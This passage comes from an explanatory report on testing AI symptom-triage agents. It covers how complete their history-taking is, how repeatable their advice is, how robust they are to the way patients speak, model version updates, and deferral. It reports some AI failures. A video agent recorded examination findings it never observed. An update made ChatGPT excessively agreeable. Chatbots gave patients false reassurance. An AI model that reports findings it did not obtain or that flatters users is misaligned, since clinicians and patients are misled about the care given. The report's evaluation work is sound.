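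An invented example shows why the missing question matters. Suppose a missed emergency again counts as much as 100 needless visits, so the agent should send someone to hospital when the risk is above about 1%. Suppose also that 3% of such men have a bleed if they take a blood thinner and 0.5% if they don't, and that one in ten takes one. An agent that never asks about blood thinners can only use the average risk of 0.75%, so it sends everyone home. If it asks, it sends 100 of every 1,000 men to hospital, of whom three have a bleed and 97 didn't need to go. Asking is worthwhile because missing those three bleeds would count as much as 300 needless visits. Asking whether the pain is dull or throbbing doesn't help if the risk stays below 1% either way, because the agent would still send the man home.

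An agent may also learn every decisive fact with most of the checklist still unasked. A woman with crushing chest pain who is sweating and breathless needs an ambulance whether or not the pain spreads, and further questions would only delay it. Low coverage is not always a fault. Researchers report coverage more often than whether the agent learned the decisive facts, probably because coverage is much easier to score.

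### Premature closure

Premature closure means settling on one explanation before the evidence supports it and no longer looking for others. For example, an agent might settle early on reflux for the woman with indigestion. It could then cover most of OLDCARTS without asking a question whose answer could count against reflux.

A tester can check the transcript for at least one question that separates the likely cause from the dangerous one. The tester can also run two versions of the case that differ only in the decisive fact, which the simulated patient reveals only when asked. If the man with the headache takes a blood thinner in one version but not the other, and the agent sends him home both times without asking about it, the agent's history was incomplete. Each version needs several runs because the agent's questions can vary by chance.

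### Where the Oxford participants lost information

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study at Oxford that measured how much information is lost between a patient and a chatbot. The data were collected between August and October 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which much stronger models have since replaced. The error rates are therefore out of date, but the method of tracing the lost information is still useful.

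The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to choose one of five levels of care and name the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors agreed on the correct level for each of the ten scenarios, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Participants used one of the three chatbots or were in a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

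When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of participants using the models. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

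The transcripts show that the models named a relevant condition during the conversations in about 69% of cases on average, some 26 percentage points below their result with the full text. Missing information was one reason. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing too much on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message where the country was not central to the case.

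The larger loss, at least 34 points, came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. Better questions could have reduced only the loss during the conversation. To reduce the loss afterwards, an agent has to commit to clear advice and check that the patient understands it.

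The participants had all the facts on the screen and still left some out. Real patients have no written description to refer to, although they know their own symptoms and have more reason to describe them carefully.

### What changed when the agent led the interview

The Oxford participants mostly decided what to tell the chatbot. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent does better when it leads the questioning. SymptomAI is a Google research system that ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. Of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled, 13,917 completed at least one conversation about their own symptoms.

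The researchers randomised them to five versions of the agent:

- **User-led:** the model replied as it normally would, but only on health topics.
- **Fixed questions:** the agent worked through a set list covering the symptom, existing conditions and risk factors.
- **Flexible questions:** the agent covered similar ground in its own words and could leave out what was irrelevant.
- **Free questions with a running list:** the agent chose its own questions and showed possible diagnoses after each reply.
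- **Free questions with a final list:** the agent chose its own questions and gave diagnoses only at the end.

The four interviewing versions could ask at most two questions per message. The researchers measured accuracy against diagnoses that participants said they had received from a healthcare provider. Only 1,228 participants reported a usable diagnosis, and three family physicians assessed 517 of these cases. The agent was counted as correct if the reported diagnosis was among its first five.

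Each interviewing version was significantly more accurate than the user-led one. Breda and colleagues report an average gain of 27.57% but don't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The interviewing versions averaged about 75% accuracy, so the user-led version was right in about 59% of cases if the gain is relative and about 47% if it is in percentage points. Either gain is large for a change in instructions to the same model.

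Some of the gain may come from listing more diagnoses rather than from asking questions. The researchers instructed the interviewing versions to give five diagnoses at the end, but the user-led version's instructions mentioned a list only as a condition for finishing. Some user-led conversations contained no list, so the researchers had to generate one afterwards for a supplementary analysis. An agent that offers fewer diagnoses has fewer chances to include the right one. It would be fairer to generate five diagnoses from every transcript in the same way.

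The choice between prepared and free questions mattered less. The two versions based on standard history-taking questions reached 77.5% and the two with free questions reached 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.235). A study of this size could still miss a modest advantage for either approach.

SymptomAI was also more accurate than physicians who read the same transcripts, but those physicians could not ask their own questions. The comparison therefore tests reasoning from a given history and does not show whether SymptomAI or the physicians would have taken a better history.

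The main limit for safety is that the outcome measured was diagnosis, not level of care. In one published example, a clinician rated a conversation as high quality because it gave enough information to diagnose a urinary tract infection correctly. Yet the agent had not established the patient's sex, since its list of diagnoses included an ovarian cyst "if you are female". It also had not asked directly about pregnancy, which would make prompt treatment more important. The fixed list similarly omits regular medicines, although it covers existing conditions. Because the instructions forbid other topics, this version could easily have missed the blood thinner in the head injury case.

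Breda and colleagues came closer to measuring decisive facts by asking the physicians who read each transcript what crucial additional questions they would have asked. A developer could ask physicians the same thing about every test conversation, then check whether the answers to those questions would have changed the level of care.

### How testers score completeness

To score thousands of conversations, a tester needs to write down in advance what the agent should ask. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides such criteria for 5,200 synthetic cases, more than 60,000 in total, or about 12 per case. A language model drafts "must-ask" items for each case from clinical guidelines. A second model scores the draft for relevance and coverage, and a further check rejects it if it omits red flags that the guidelines require. Three experts then vote on each item, which stays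 if at least two vote to keep it.

Each item also has a weight for its importance. Language models read the finished conversation and mark each item as satisfied or not, and the score is:

**Case score = total weight of the satisfied items ÷ total weight of all items**

The agents could ask questions for up to 12 turns or stop earlier. Their instructions specified which aspects of the interview would count. The best of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still reached only about 52% coverage, after nine or ten turns. GPT-5 started more slowly, with under 30% after four turns, but kept improving. DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40%, and Qwen3-235B rarely passed 35% even in long conversations. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

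A weighted average can also be high when the agent has missed the one fact that mattered. Suppose the list for the man with the headache gives a weight of 5 to blood thinners, 3 each to vomiting, confusion and loss of consciousness, and 1 to each of the eight OLDCARTS items. An agent that asks about everything except blood thinners scores 17 out of 22, or 77%, and sends him home. The share of cases in which the agent obtained every decisive fact would be more informative. This standard is much harder to meet. An agent that has a 90% chance of obtaining each of four decisive facts, independently of the others, obtains all four only 66% of the time.

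Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, found that ranking agents by their average score can give the wrong order for a particular patient. At Kyoto University, they compared a commercial multiple-choice symptom checker with four agents built on one small model, Qwen3-14B. The agents had either detailed or minimal instructions, with or without a reasoning step before each reply. Six people without medical training played the patients in 66 cases, and three physicians marked the transcripts against a checklist for each case.

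| Agent | Whole checklist | Past medical history | Family history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, reasoning | 72.3% | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| Detailed instructions, no reasoning | 59.8% | 36.0% | 7.1% |
| Minimal instructions, reasoning | 60.5% | 53.5% | 58.9% |
| Minimal instructions, no reasoning | 54.0% | 45.6% | 21.4% |
| Multiple-choice symptom checker | 51.1% | 94.7% | 3.6% |

Past medical history includes ongoing treatments, such as a blood thinner. The symptom checker had the lowest overall coverage but the highest coverage of past medical history, so it might have been the safest of the five for the man with the headache.

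The detailed instructions put past medical history after the present illness, and the software ended every conversation at 15 turns without telling the language model about the limit. Agents without reasoning tended to stay on topics early in the instructions. An agent with a limited number of turns should therefore ask early about the facts that most change the risk, such as blood thinners after a head injury, even if a textbook would place them later.

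The checklist can also include items the agent was not told to ask about. Even the best agent covered only 45.3% of social history, partly because its instructions mentioned only smoking and alcohol, while the checklist also included items such as occupation. A low score like this may reflect the choice of items more than the agent's skill.

Both studies used simulated patients, who may be easier to interview than real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model, the simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the humans. The two groups also struggled with different scenarios. A high coverage score with a simulated patient therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent can get the same facts from a person.

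### Blocking the diagnosis until the fields are full

If agents stop asking too early, a developer can have ordinary program code, rather than the language model, decide whether questioning can end. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which code keeps a record of the eight OLDCARTS fields. When the questioning agent signals that it is ready for a diagnosis, the code checks the record. If any field is empty, the code refuses and sends back a list of the missing fields.

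The researchers tested it on 150 simulated patients based on medical exam questions, using Llama 3.1 70B, an older model. Without the block, the agent filled 2.4 of the eight fields on average and diagnosed 38.0% of cases correctly. With the block, it filled 6.4 fields but diagnosed only 32.7% correctly. The difference in accuracy is eight cases out of 150 and could easily be due to chance, but filling more than twice as many fields did not visibly improve diagnosis.

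The full system did better, at 49.3%, but it generated five separate sets of diagnoses and counted as correct if any of them contained the right answer, which gave it more attempts than the other two versions. Srivastava and colleagues did not test five attempts without the block, so the 11.3-percentage-point improvement can't be credited to more complete histories.

The block also doesn't ensure that the patient has given the information, because the code marks a field as full when the agent asks about it, before the patient has replied. In one of the published SymptomAI conversations, a user typed "Fatigue", the agent asked several questions at once about duration, severity and other symptoms, and the user answered "Headache". Srivastava and colleagues' code would have marked severity as full at that point, although the answer didn't mention it. Their system also goes on to diagnosis after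 15 turns even if fields are still empty, which is the main reason the average stayed below eight.

A hard block could still be useful with a better list. For a head injury, the code could require answers about blood thinners, vomiting and loss of consciousness before the agent can recommend staying at home. The block should not delay a recommendation to call an ambulance, because the remaining questions are unnecessary once the agent has found an emergency.

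### When more questions make things worse

Asking more questions can make a history more complete, but patients who are ill or worried may answer carelessly after the tenth question, or close the app before they get any advice. There is little direct evidence on this. About 26,000 people who enrolled in the SymptomAI study never completed a conversation, but that number alone doesn't show whether the questions put them off. Thawinwisan and colleagues chose their limit of 15 turns partly to reduce the burden on the people playing the patients. Repeated questions try patients' patience without adding to the history, and the same study found agents repeating questions that the patient had clearly answered in 4 of 66 conversations with the best agent and 10 of 66 with the one that had minimal instructions and no reasoning.

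More answers from a patient can also make the important one harder to find. In two of the 30 Oxford conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the model started with correct suggestions and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. Broad screening also produces false alarms, because patients without an emergency sometimes say yes to questions about red flags. Suppose an agent asks 20 such questions and these patients have a 5% chance of a misleading yes to each. If the answers are independent, 64% of these patients will say yes at least once. Sending all of them to hospital would result in very high overtriage, but an agent that learns to discount a single yes may miss a real warning.

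This is a good argument against long checklists, but not against interviewing. The SymptomAI agents improved on the user-led conversations while asking at most two questions per message. An agent should prefer the question whose answer is most likely to change the decision, and stop when no remaining answer would change it. On the invented numbers for head injuries, asking 1,000 men one short question about blood thinners finds three bleeds. A developer who has to shorten the interview should cut questions about the character of the pain before the one about blood thinners.

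### What a patient cannot type

Some decisive facts are hard to obtain by text, however good the questions are. A clinician on a video call can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, while an agent in a text chat depends on the patient to notice and report it. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a flare-up of chronic lung disease who might never mention in a chat how breathless he is. The transcript could look excellent, with polite and relevant questions throughout, and still lack this fact.

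Google's AI co-clinician talks with the patient over live audio and video. One part handles the conversation, while a planning part keeps track of the symptoms, the possible causes and what remains to be asked or examined. Ten resident physicians played patients in 120 consultations covering 20 scenarios. The consultations were divided equally among the full system, a version without the planning part, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and primary care physicians.

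The system observed several signs that a text chat could not have. It watched a patient with asthma use an inhaler, noticed that he had not shaken it and was holding it too far from his mouth, and corrected him. It guided a patient through a shoulder test that revealed the pain and weakness of a rotator cuff injury. It asked another patient to press below the ribs on the right while breathing in, and the patient's breath caught, a sign of gallbladder disease. It also recognised skin lesions on the knuckles that are typical of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin.

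Physicians were clearly better at examination overall, and at finding red flags:

| Part of the consultation | AI co-clinician | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 51% | 73% |
| Red flags | 67% | 87% |
| Treatment steps | 69% | 88% |
| Triage | 92% | 92% |

Many of the failures were basic omissions that better visual perception would not fix. In a depression scenario, the system did not screen properly for self-harm, which it could have done by text. It told another patient to "follow my finger", although it has no fingers. Removing the planning component lowered scores in every area, and some of the largest drops were in history-taking and red flags. This supports keeping an explicit record of what information is still missing, as long as the record is tailored to the patient's problem rather than taken from one fixed list.

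The equal triage scores show that an agent can choose the right level of care without asking about every red flag. In the unstable angina scenario, the system often ended the conversation early and insisted that the patient go to an emergency department. It lost marks for not naming the next tests, but it had already given the patient at home the advice that mattered. In other scenarios, an agent that misses questions may choose the correct level of care by luck, and would then choose wrongly for a slightly different patient.

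The study probably overstates how well the system would examine real patients. The actors were doctors who knew how to perform each test and what it should show, and they also graded the consultations. They knew when they were talking to a physician, which may have raised or lowered their scores. Shah and colleagues chose scenarios in which sight and sound mattered and did not include a text chat for comparison, so it remains unknown how much video helps.

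Video also introduced a new kind of error. The system sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, including sounds a clinician would need a stethoscope to hear, because they fitted the expected course of the case. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion". This error is more dangerous than an empty field because a clinician reading the notes has no reason to repeat an examination that appears to have been done. Shah and colleagues recommend that agents label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. A tester could then compare the labels with the recording and count only the facts the agent obtained.

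## Giving the same advice each time: repeatability, robustness and version changes

An agent can ask every decisive question and still give different advice the next time. People often call this a lack of reproducibility, a term that covers three properties that need separate tests.

| Property | What changes between tests | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing | The case, its wording and the product version |
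| Robustness | The wording, or the kind of patient who tells the story | The medical facts and the product version |
| Stability across versions | The model or another part of the product | The case and its wording |

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. For example, it might always give the same answer to the same text, but send a woman to hospital when she writes that she is short of breath and tell her to rest when she writes that she is "a bit puffed".

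### Why the advice varies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same question differently because its token probabilities can shift slightly between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.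 A patient's advice could therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how often models change their verdict when sent the same request again. The task was to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, which is simpler to score than a consultation. Suzuki sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each through two suppliers), five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one request. Eight did not accept a temperature of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it but still changed its verdict within a day on 4 of the 70 requests through one supplier, and on none through the other.

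A company that runs its own model can make its outputs fully repeatable. Suzuki did this with an open model and a software feature that makes each result independent of the other requests in its batch, and all 700 outputs were identical. With the feature off and eight users sending requests at once, the verdict varied on 5 of the 70 requests. The run took 18% longer with the feature on.

A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still conduct a consultation differently each time, because patients vary how they word their answers. If a woman with indigestion answers "not really" instead of "no" to a question about chest pain, the agent may ask a different next question and learn different facts. Testers can separate variation in the final decision from variation in the conversation by rerunning only the decision on a saved transcript, then rerunning the whole conversation.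 The second test measures the variation that patients would face.

### Measuring agreement between runs

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which every run gives the same level of care. Cai and colleagues ran each of their 50 urology cases three times, and the six models gave the same level all three times in 78% to 96% of cases. This share tends to fall as the number of runs rises, so results from three runs and ten runs aren't comparable.

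Agreement can also look high by chance when most patients get the same advice. Kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Suppose an agent sends 10% of patients to emergency care in each of two runs, and the runs agree on 90% of patients. Two runs that each picked 10% at random would agree on 82%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The low value is appropriate because half of the patients whom the agent sent to emergency care in one run got different advice in the other. A weighted kappa also counts a disagreement of two levels of urgency as worse than a disagreement of one.

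Neither measure depends on whether the advice is right. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 cases 20 times through each of their two triage tools. The tool with added rules gave each case the same urgency level every time, while the other gave its most common level in 85% of runs on average. But in their larger test, the tool with added rules undertriaged more than twice as often as the other. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with Gemma 2, a small model. On 77 of 200 exam questions, it chose the same wrong answer under all five styles of instruction.

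A stricter measure is the chance that all of *k* runs are correct, usually written pass^k. For independent runs, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) calculates this as the chance of a correct answer in one run raised to the power *k*. If an agent is right 95% of the time on a case, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

An agent with an average accuracy of 95% may be correct on all ten runs in anywhere from about 60% to 95% of cases. The figure is about 60% if the agent has an independent 5% chance of error on every run of every case, and 95% if it is always right on 95 of 100 cases and always wrong on the other five. A company has to run the cases repeatedly to find out its agent's figure. *ALLMTS* (2026) did so for a triage system that follows written guidelines, and the system was correct on all ten runs in 47 of 50 scenarios.

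For emergencies, it is also useful to count the cases missed in at least one run. Cai and colleagues did this over three runs, counting any advice to seek less than emergency care as a miss. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 6.7% of emergencies in an average run, but missed 12% in at least one of the three runs.

### Two agents with the same error rate

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on the same tasks every time from one that fails at random. Suppose two agents each average 95% accuracy on the same 100 emergencies. The consistent agent always misses the same five, while the erratic agent has an independent 5% chance of missing each case on every run.

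| | Consistent agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average misses per 100 emergencies | 5 | 5 |
| Cases correct in all ten runs | 95 | About 60 |
| Chance that asking again corrects a miss | 0% | 95% |
| Misses after a majority vote of three runs | 5% | 0.7% |

The two agents are equally safe for a single consultation if the 100 cases are equally common among real patients. If one of the five is a common emergency, such as a heart attack that feels like indigestion, the consistent agent will miss far more than 5% of real emergencies, and patients with that condition will bear most of the harm. The erratic agent will still miss 5%, whatever the mix of cases. Its patients also benefit from asking again after a miss. But a frightened patient told to call an ambulance might keep asking until she gets a more reassuring answer, and she has a 40% chance of getting one within ten attempts.

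The consistent agent is easier to test if the test includes the five cases it misses, because one run exposes them all. If the test leaves them out, the agent scores 100% and repeating the test won't reveal the misses. Any large set of emergencies gives a fair estimate of the erratic agent's average performance, but a tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular case fail at least once. If a developer finds five of the erratic agent's misses, changes its instructions and reruns those cases once, there is a 77% chance that all five will pass even if the change did nothing.

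The erratic agent is still easier to repair. The software can make the final decision three times and take the majority, which cuts the miss rate from 5% to 0.7%. Voting doesn't help the consistent agent, whose developer has to work out why it misses those five cases. Voting also can't recover a fact that the agent never asked about, because all three decisions would use the same conversation.

With that repair, the erratic agent is the safer of the two. Rabanser and colleagues follow safety engineering in generally preferring predictable failures to unpredictable ones. That makes sense when the people in charge know the failures and can plan for them, but a patient doesn't know whether her illness is one of the five.

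Real models seem to behave more like the consistent agent. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 cases, ten times each. Taking the majority answer lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points, so most errors were not random ones that a vote could remove. Choosing the least urgent of the ten answers raised accuracy by 4 points, because most errors were overtriage. That rule would be dangerous in emergencies, because if even one of the ten answers missed the emergency, it would become the final advice.

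### The respiratory benchmark

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested the repeatability of chatbots of a kind patients already use. They wrote or collected 150 questions about breathing problems, 50 each at low, moderate and high risk. High risk meant the patient needed an emergency department or ambulance immediately. They put every question to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in early July 2026 and again about ten days later, each time in a new conversation.

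Two respiratory physicians scored the 900 answers without knowing which model or round each one came from. They compared each answer with a standard an expert panel had set beforehand, and a third physician settled the important disagreements. Two answers counted as consistent if they would lead the patient to do the same thing, even if the wording differed.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
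|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent pairs of answers | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Pairs with a major difference in triage | 2 of 150 | 5 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Triage agreement between rounds (weighted κ) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Triage agreement with the standard (weighted κ) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Undertriage, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Major safety errors, high-risk questions | 4 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
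| Major safety errors, all other questions | 1 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

(The rows on undertriage, safety errors and agreement with the standard describe the first round.)

Major safety errors included false reassurance and unsafe advice about medicines or oxygen. Most came from the high-risk third of the questions, so a test of mainly routine questions would have made all three models look much safer. Each model's advice also agreed more closely with the experts' standard than with its own advice in the other round. High agreement with a reference standard therefore doesn't guarantee that a patient will get the same advice twice.

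Xiao and colleagues did not report how many questions got clinically unacceptable answers in both rounds, but their other figures allow an estimate. ChatGPT gave 18 unacceptable answers in the first round. The totals for both rounds and the kappa between them imply that about 15 of those questions got an unacceptable answer again. If the errors had been random, only two or three would have. The same calculation gives about 21 of 28 for Gemini and 28 of 39 for Grok. A patient who got an unacceptable answer and asked again would usually get another.

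Two runs per question are too few to show how often a rare error occurs. The researchers used the public websites, where they couldn't see or control the exact version, so an unannounced update between the rounds may have caused some of the differences. The benchmark therefore measures repeatability and stability across versions together. This fairly reflects what users of a public chatbot experience, but the maker of a doctor agent should test the two separately.

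### Which differences matter

Doctors disagree with each other too. *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* found a kappa of only 0.22 between two ophthalmologists who triaged the same patients. The narrow urgency categories may explain some of this disagreement, since another eye study with three broad categories reported a kappa of 0.91 between an online tool and its reference standard.

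Disagreement between doctors is a good reason to accept more than one answer in a test. Xiao and colleagues set a range of acceptable answers to some questions in advance. Of ChatGPT's first-round answers, 77.3% matched the exact level of care, and 88.7% were exact or within the range. Without the range, the test would have counted 17 reasonable answers as errors.

An agent that contradicts itself is harder to excuse than two doctors who disagree. The doctors bring different experience to a case, so a second opinion can add something. When one agent gives two answers to the same text, the difference comes from chance and gives the patient no information about her illness. Even if "today" and "within three days" are both acceptable answers, there is no medical reason for one patient to wait longer than another with the same symptoms.

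An agent can also remove some causes of disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed how physicians scored answers in a large set of medical conversations. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that they disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. These gaps in information explained only about 3% of the variation, so asking better questions would not remove most of the disagreement. But if an agent's advice varies because it doesn't know whether a patient takes a blood thinner, it should ask her.

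The agent must therefore give the same advice from run to run on the level of care, the choice and dose of any medicine, whether to stop one, and the warning signs that should make the patient seek help. Wording, length, tone and the order of the questions can vary, as long as the agent still obtains the decisive facts. It is harder to say whether its reasons can vary. In Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of 70 requests but cited different evidence on 23. A patient might not notice a change in the reasons, but a clinician who takes over the case could be misled about why the agent gave its advice.

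### The same illness from a different patient

Testers check robustness by changing something that should not affect the advice and seeing whether the advice changes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the description more colourful or more hesitant. They first removed cases that contained gender-specific medical terms, because a patient's sex should sometimes change the advice. Physicians and five older models then judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral.

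On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians (90.5%). Colourful language reduced its accuracy by 10 points. Some rewrites might have changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict had not changed. The models' accuracy still fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points, while the physicians' rose by 0.8. Selecting cases this way favours the physicians, but the result is still strong evidence against the models, because they changed their advice where most doctors saw no reason to.

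Health literacy may matter more than tone. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) varied the education, fluency, occupation and mood of simulated patients while keeping the medical facts the same. Every model diagnosed more accurately as the patients' education rose. Broken language also reduced accuracy, non-native phrasing reduced it less, and mood had only a modest effect. In one case, a patient with low literacy talked about "eating too much salt", and the model suggested stomach and bowel problems. A more educated version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, which led the model to ask about breathlessness when lying down, a sign of heart failure.

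Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell each of 1,000 exam cases in three voices, one clinical, one describing worries about money and work, and one drawing on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve small open models made 26% more errors on the two nonclinical versions. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia said that he did not see "phantoms or spirits", but most of the models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations.

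Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having the same model rewrite the story as a clinical case and then answer from the rewrite halved the gap. The rewrites sometimes included invented but plausible details, so developers would need to check them against what the patient said. The nonclinical versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, which makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to voice, although length did not explain the gap in the researchers' own analysis. Physicians also found the nonclinical versions less realistic. Recordings of real patients who speak different dialects would be a better test.

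The language a patient uses can change an agent's advice. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same case in six languages: a 38-year-old with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. The model rated the severity at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10 in every language but recommended an emergency room more often in some than in others. The researchers concluded that it inferred the patient's country from the language and followed that country's habits. This might suit a patient who lives there but could mislead an immigrant or a tourist, so an agent should ask where the patient is.

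Newer models appear to be less influenced by a patient's sex and ethnicity than older ones. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* changed only the patient's stated sex and race in emergency triage cases, and found that many older models rated urgency differently, on average, for different groups. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 showed no significant differences by race. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small differences, about as many as chance would produce in 108 comparisons. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covered 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays and found that the patient's sex had very small effects in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none in GPT-5.4.

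However, reading an X-ray is very different from interviewing a patient. These tests state the patient's group as a label, but in a conversation her group also affects which words she uses and which symptoms she thinks to mention. So an agent could ignore the label and still serve some groups worse.

A company should therefore report undertriage separately for each group it intends to serve. This takes many more cases than reporting an overall rate. With ten groups, the minimum of 72 urgent cases under Verily's rule becomes 720.

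### After an update

A new version can be better on average and worse for some patients. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong:

**Negative flip rate = cases right before and wrong after ÷ all cases right before**

Suppose the old version is right on 90 of 100 cases and the new one on 93. The update might have corrected seven errors and introduced four, a negative flip rate of 4 out of 90, or 4.4%. It would have made the agent more dangerous if the four new errors were on emergencies and the seven corrected ones were on colds.

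A maker can't assume that a newer model keeps everything its predecessor got right. In the test of 22 models, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed an emergency in 2 of 20 runs without its reasoning mode and in 3 of 20 with it. Every other model, including much older ones, caught both emergencies in all of its runs. The test had only two emergency cases, so this is weak evidence about GPT-5. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* repeated 12 scenarios after about a year of updates. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, and some of the changes moved away from the guidelines.

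Poor repeatability makes these flips harder to find. If a tester ran the erratic agent twice on the 100 emergencies without updating it, about five cases would go from right to wrong. The maker should therefore run the old version several times to measure how often its answers flip without an update, then check whether more flip after the update.

Anyone relying on an earlier evaluation also has to know when the model has been updated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a name that always refers to one fixed version. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the model behind it several times. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this,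 because temperature controls how a model's output is sampled, not which model is used.

Changes outside the model can matter as much. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable in ChatGPT, though not in the version OpenAI sold to developers. A chatbot with that fault might have accepted that the 62-year-old woman had indigestion, and a tester who used the developer version would not have seen the fault.

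The maker of a doctor agent should use a fixed model version where the supplier offers one. It should also rerun a set of high-risk cases after every announced change and on a schedule, because some changes are not announced. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each request the same verdict in all five runs within a day, but its verdict on one or two requests differed between days, under the same model name.

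## Handing over, staying in scope and taking actions

No agent gives the right advice every time, so patients' safety depends partly on what happens to the cases it would get wrong. Deferral, in which the agent passes a case to a clinician, helps if it catches those cases. An agent should also defer anything outside its scope, meaning the patients, questions and actions its maker allows it to handle. If a mother asks an agent built for adults about her baby's fever, it should defer even if its answer would have been right, because nobody has tested it on babies.

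An agent that defers to a clinician must still give emergency advice. The woman with indigestion who is also sweating needs an ambulance, and an agent that leaves her case for a clinician to read the next day has undertriaged her.

### Knowing which answers are wrong

To defer well, an agent needs a signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. The obvious signal is its stated confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

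Calibration is not enough. Suppose two agents each choose the right level of care for 950 of 1,000 patients. Each hands the 100 cases it is least sure of to a clinician, who corrects every error in them.

| | Uniform agent | Sorting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% for all 1,000 | 99% for 900, 59% for 100 |
| Right answers before handover | 950 | 891 + 59 = 950 |
| Errors left after handover | 45 | 9 |

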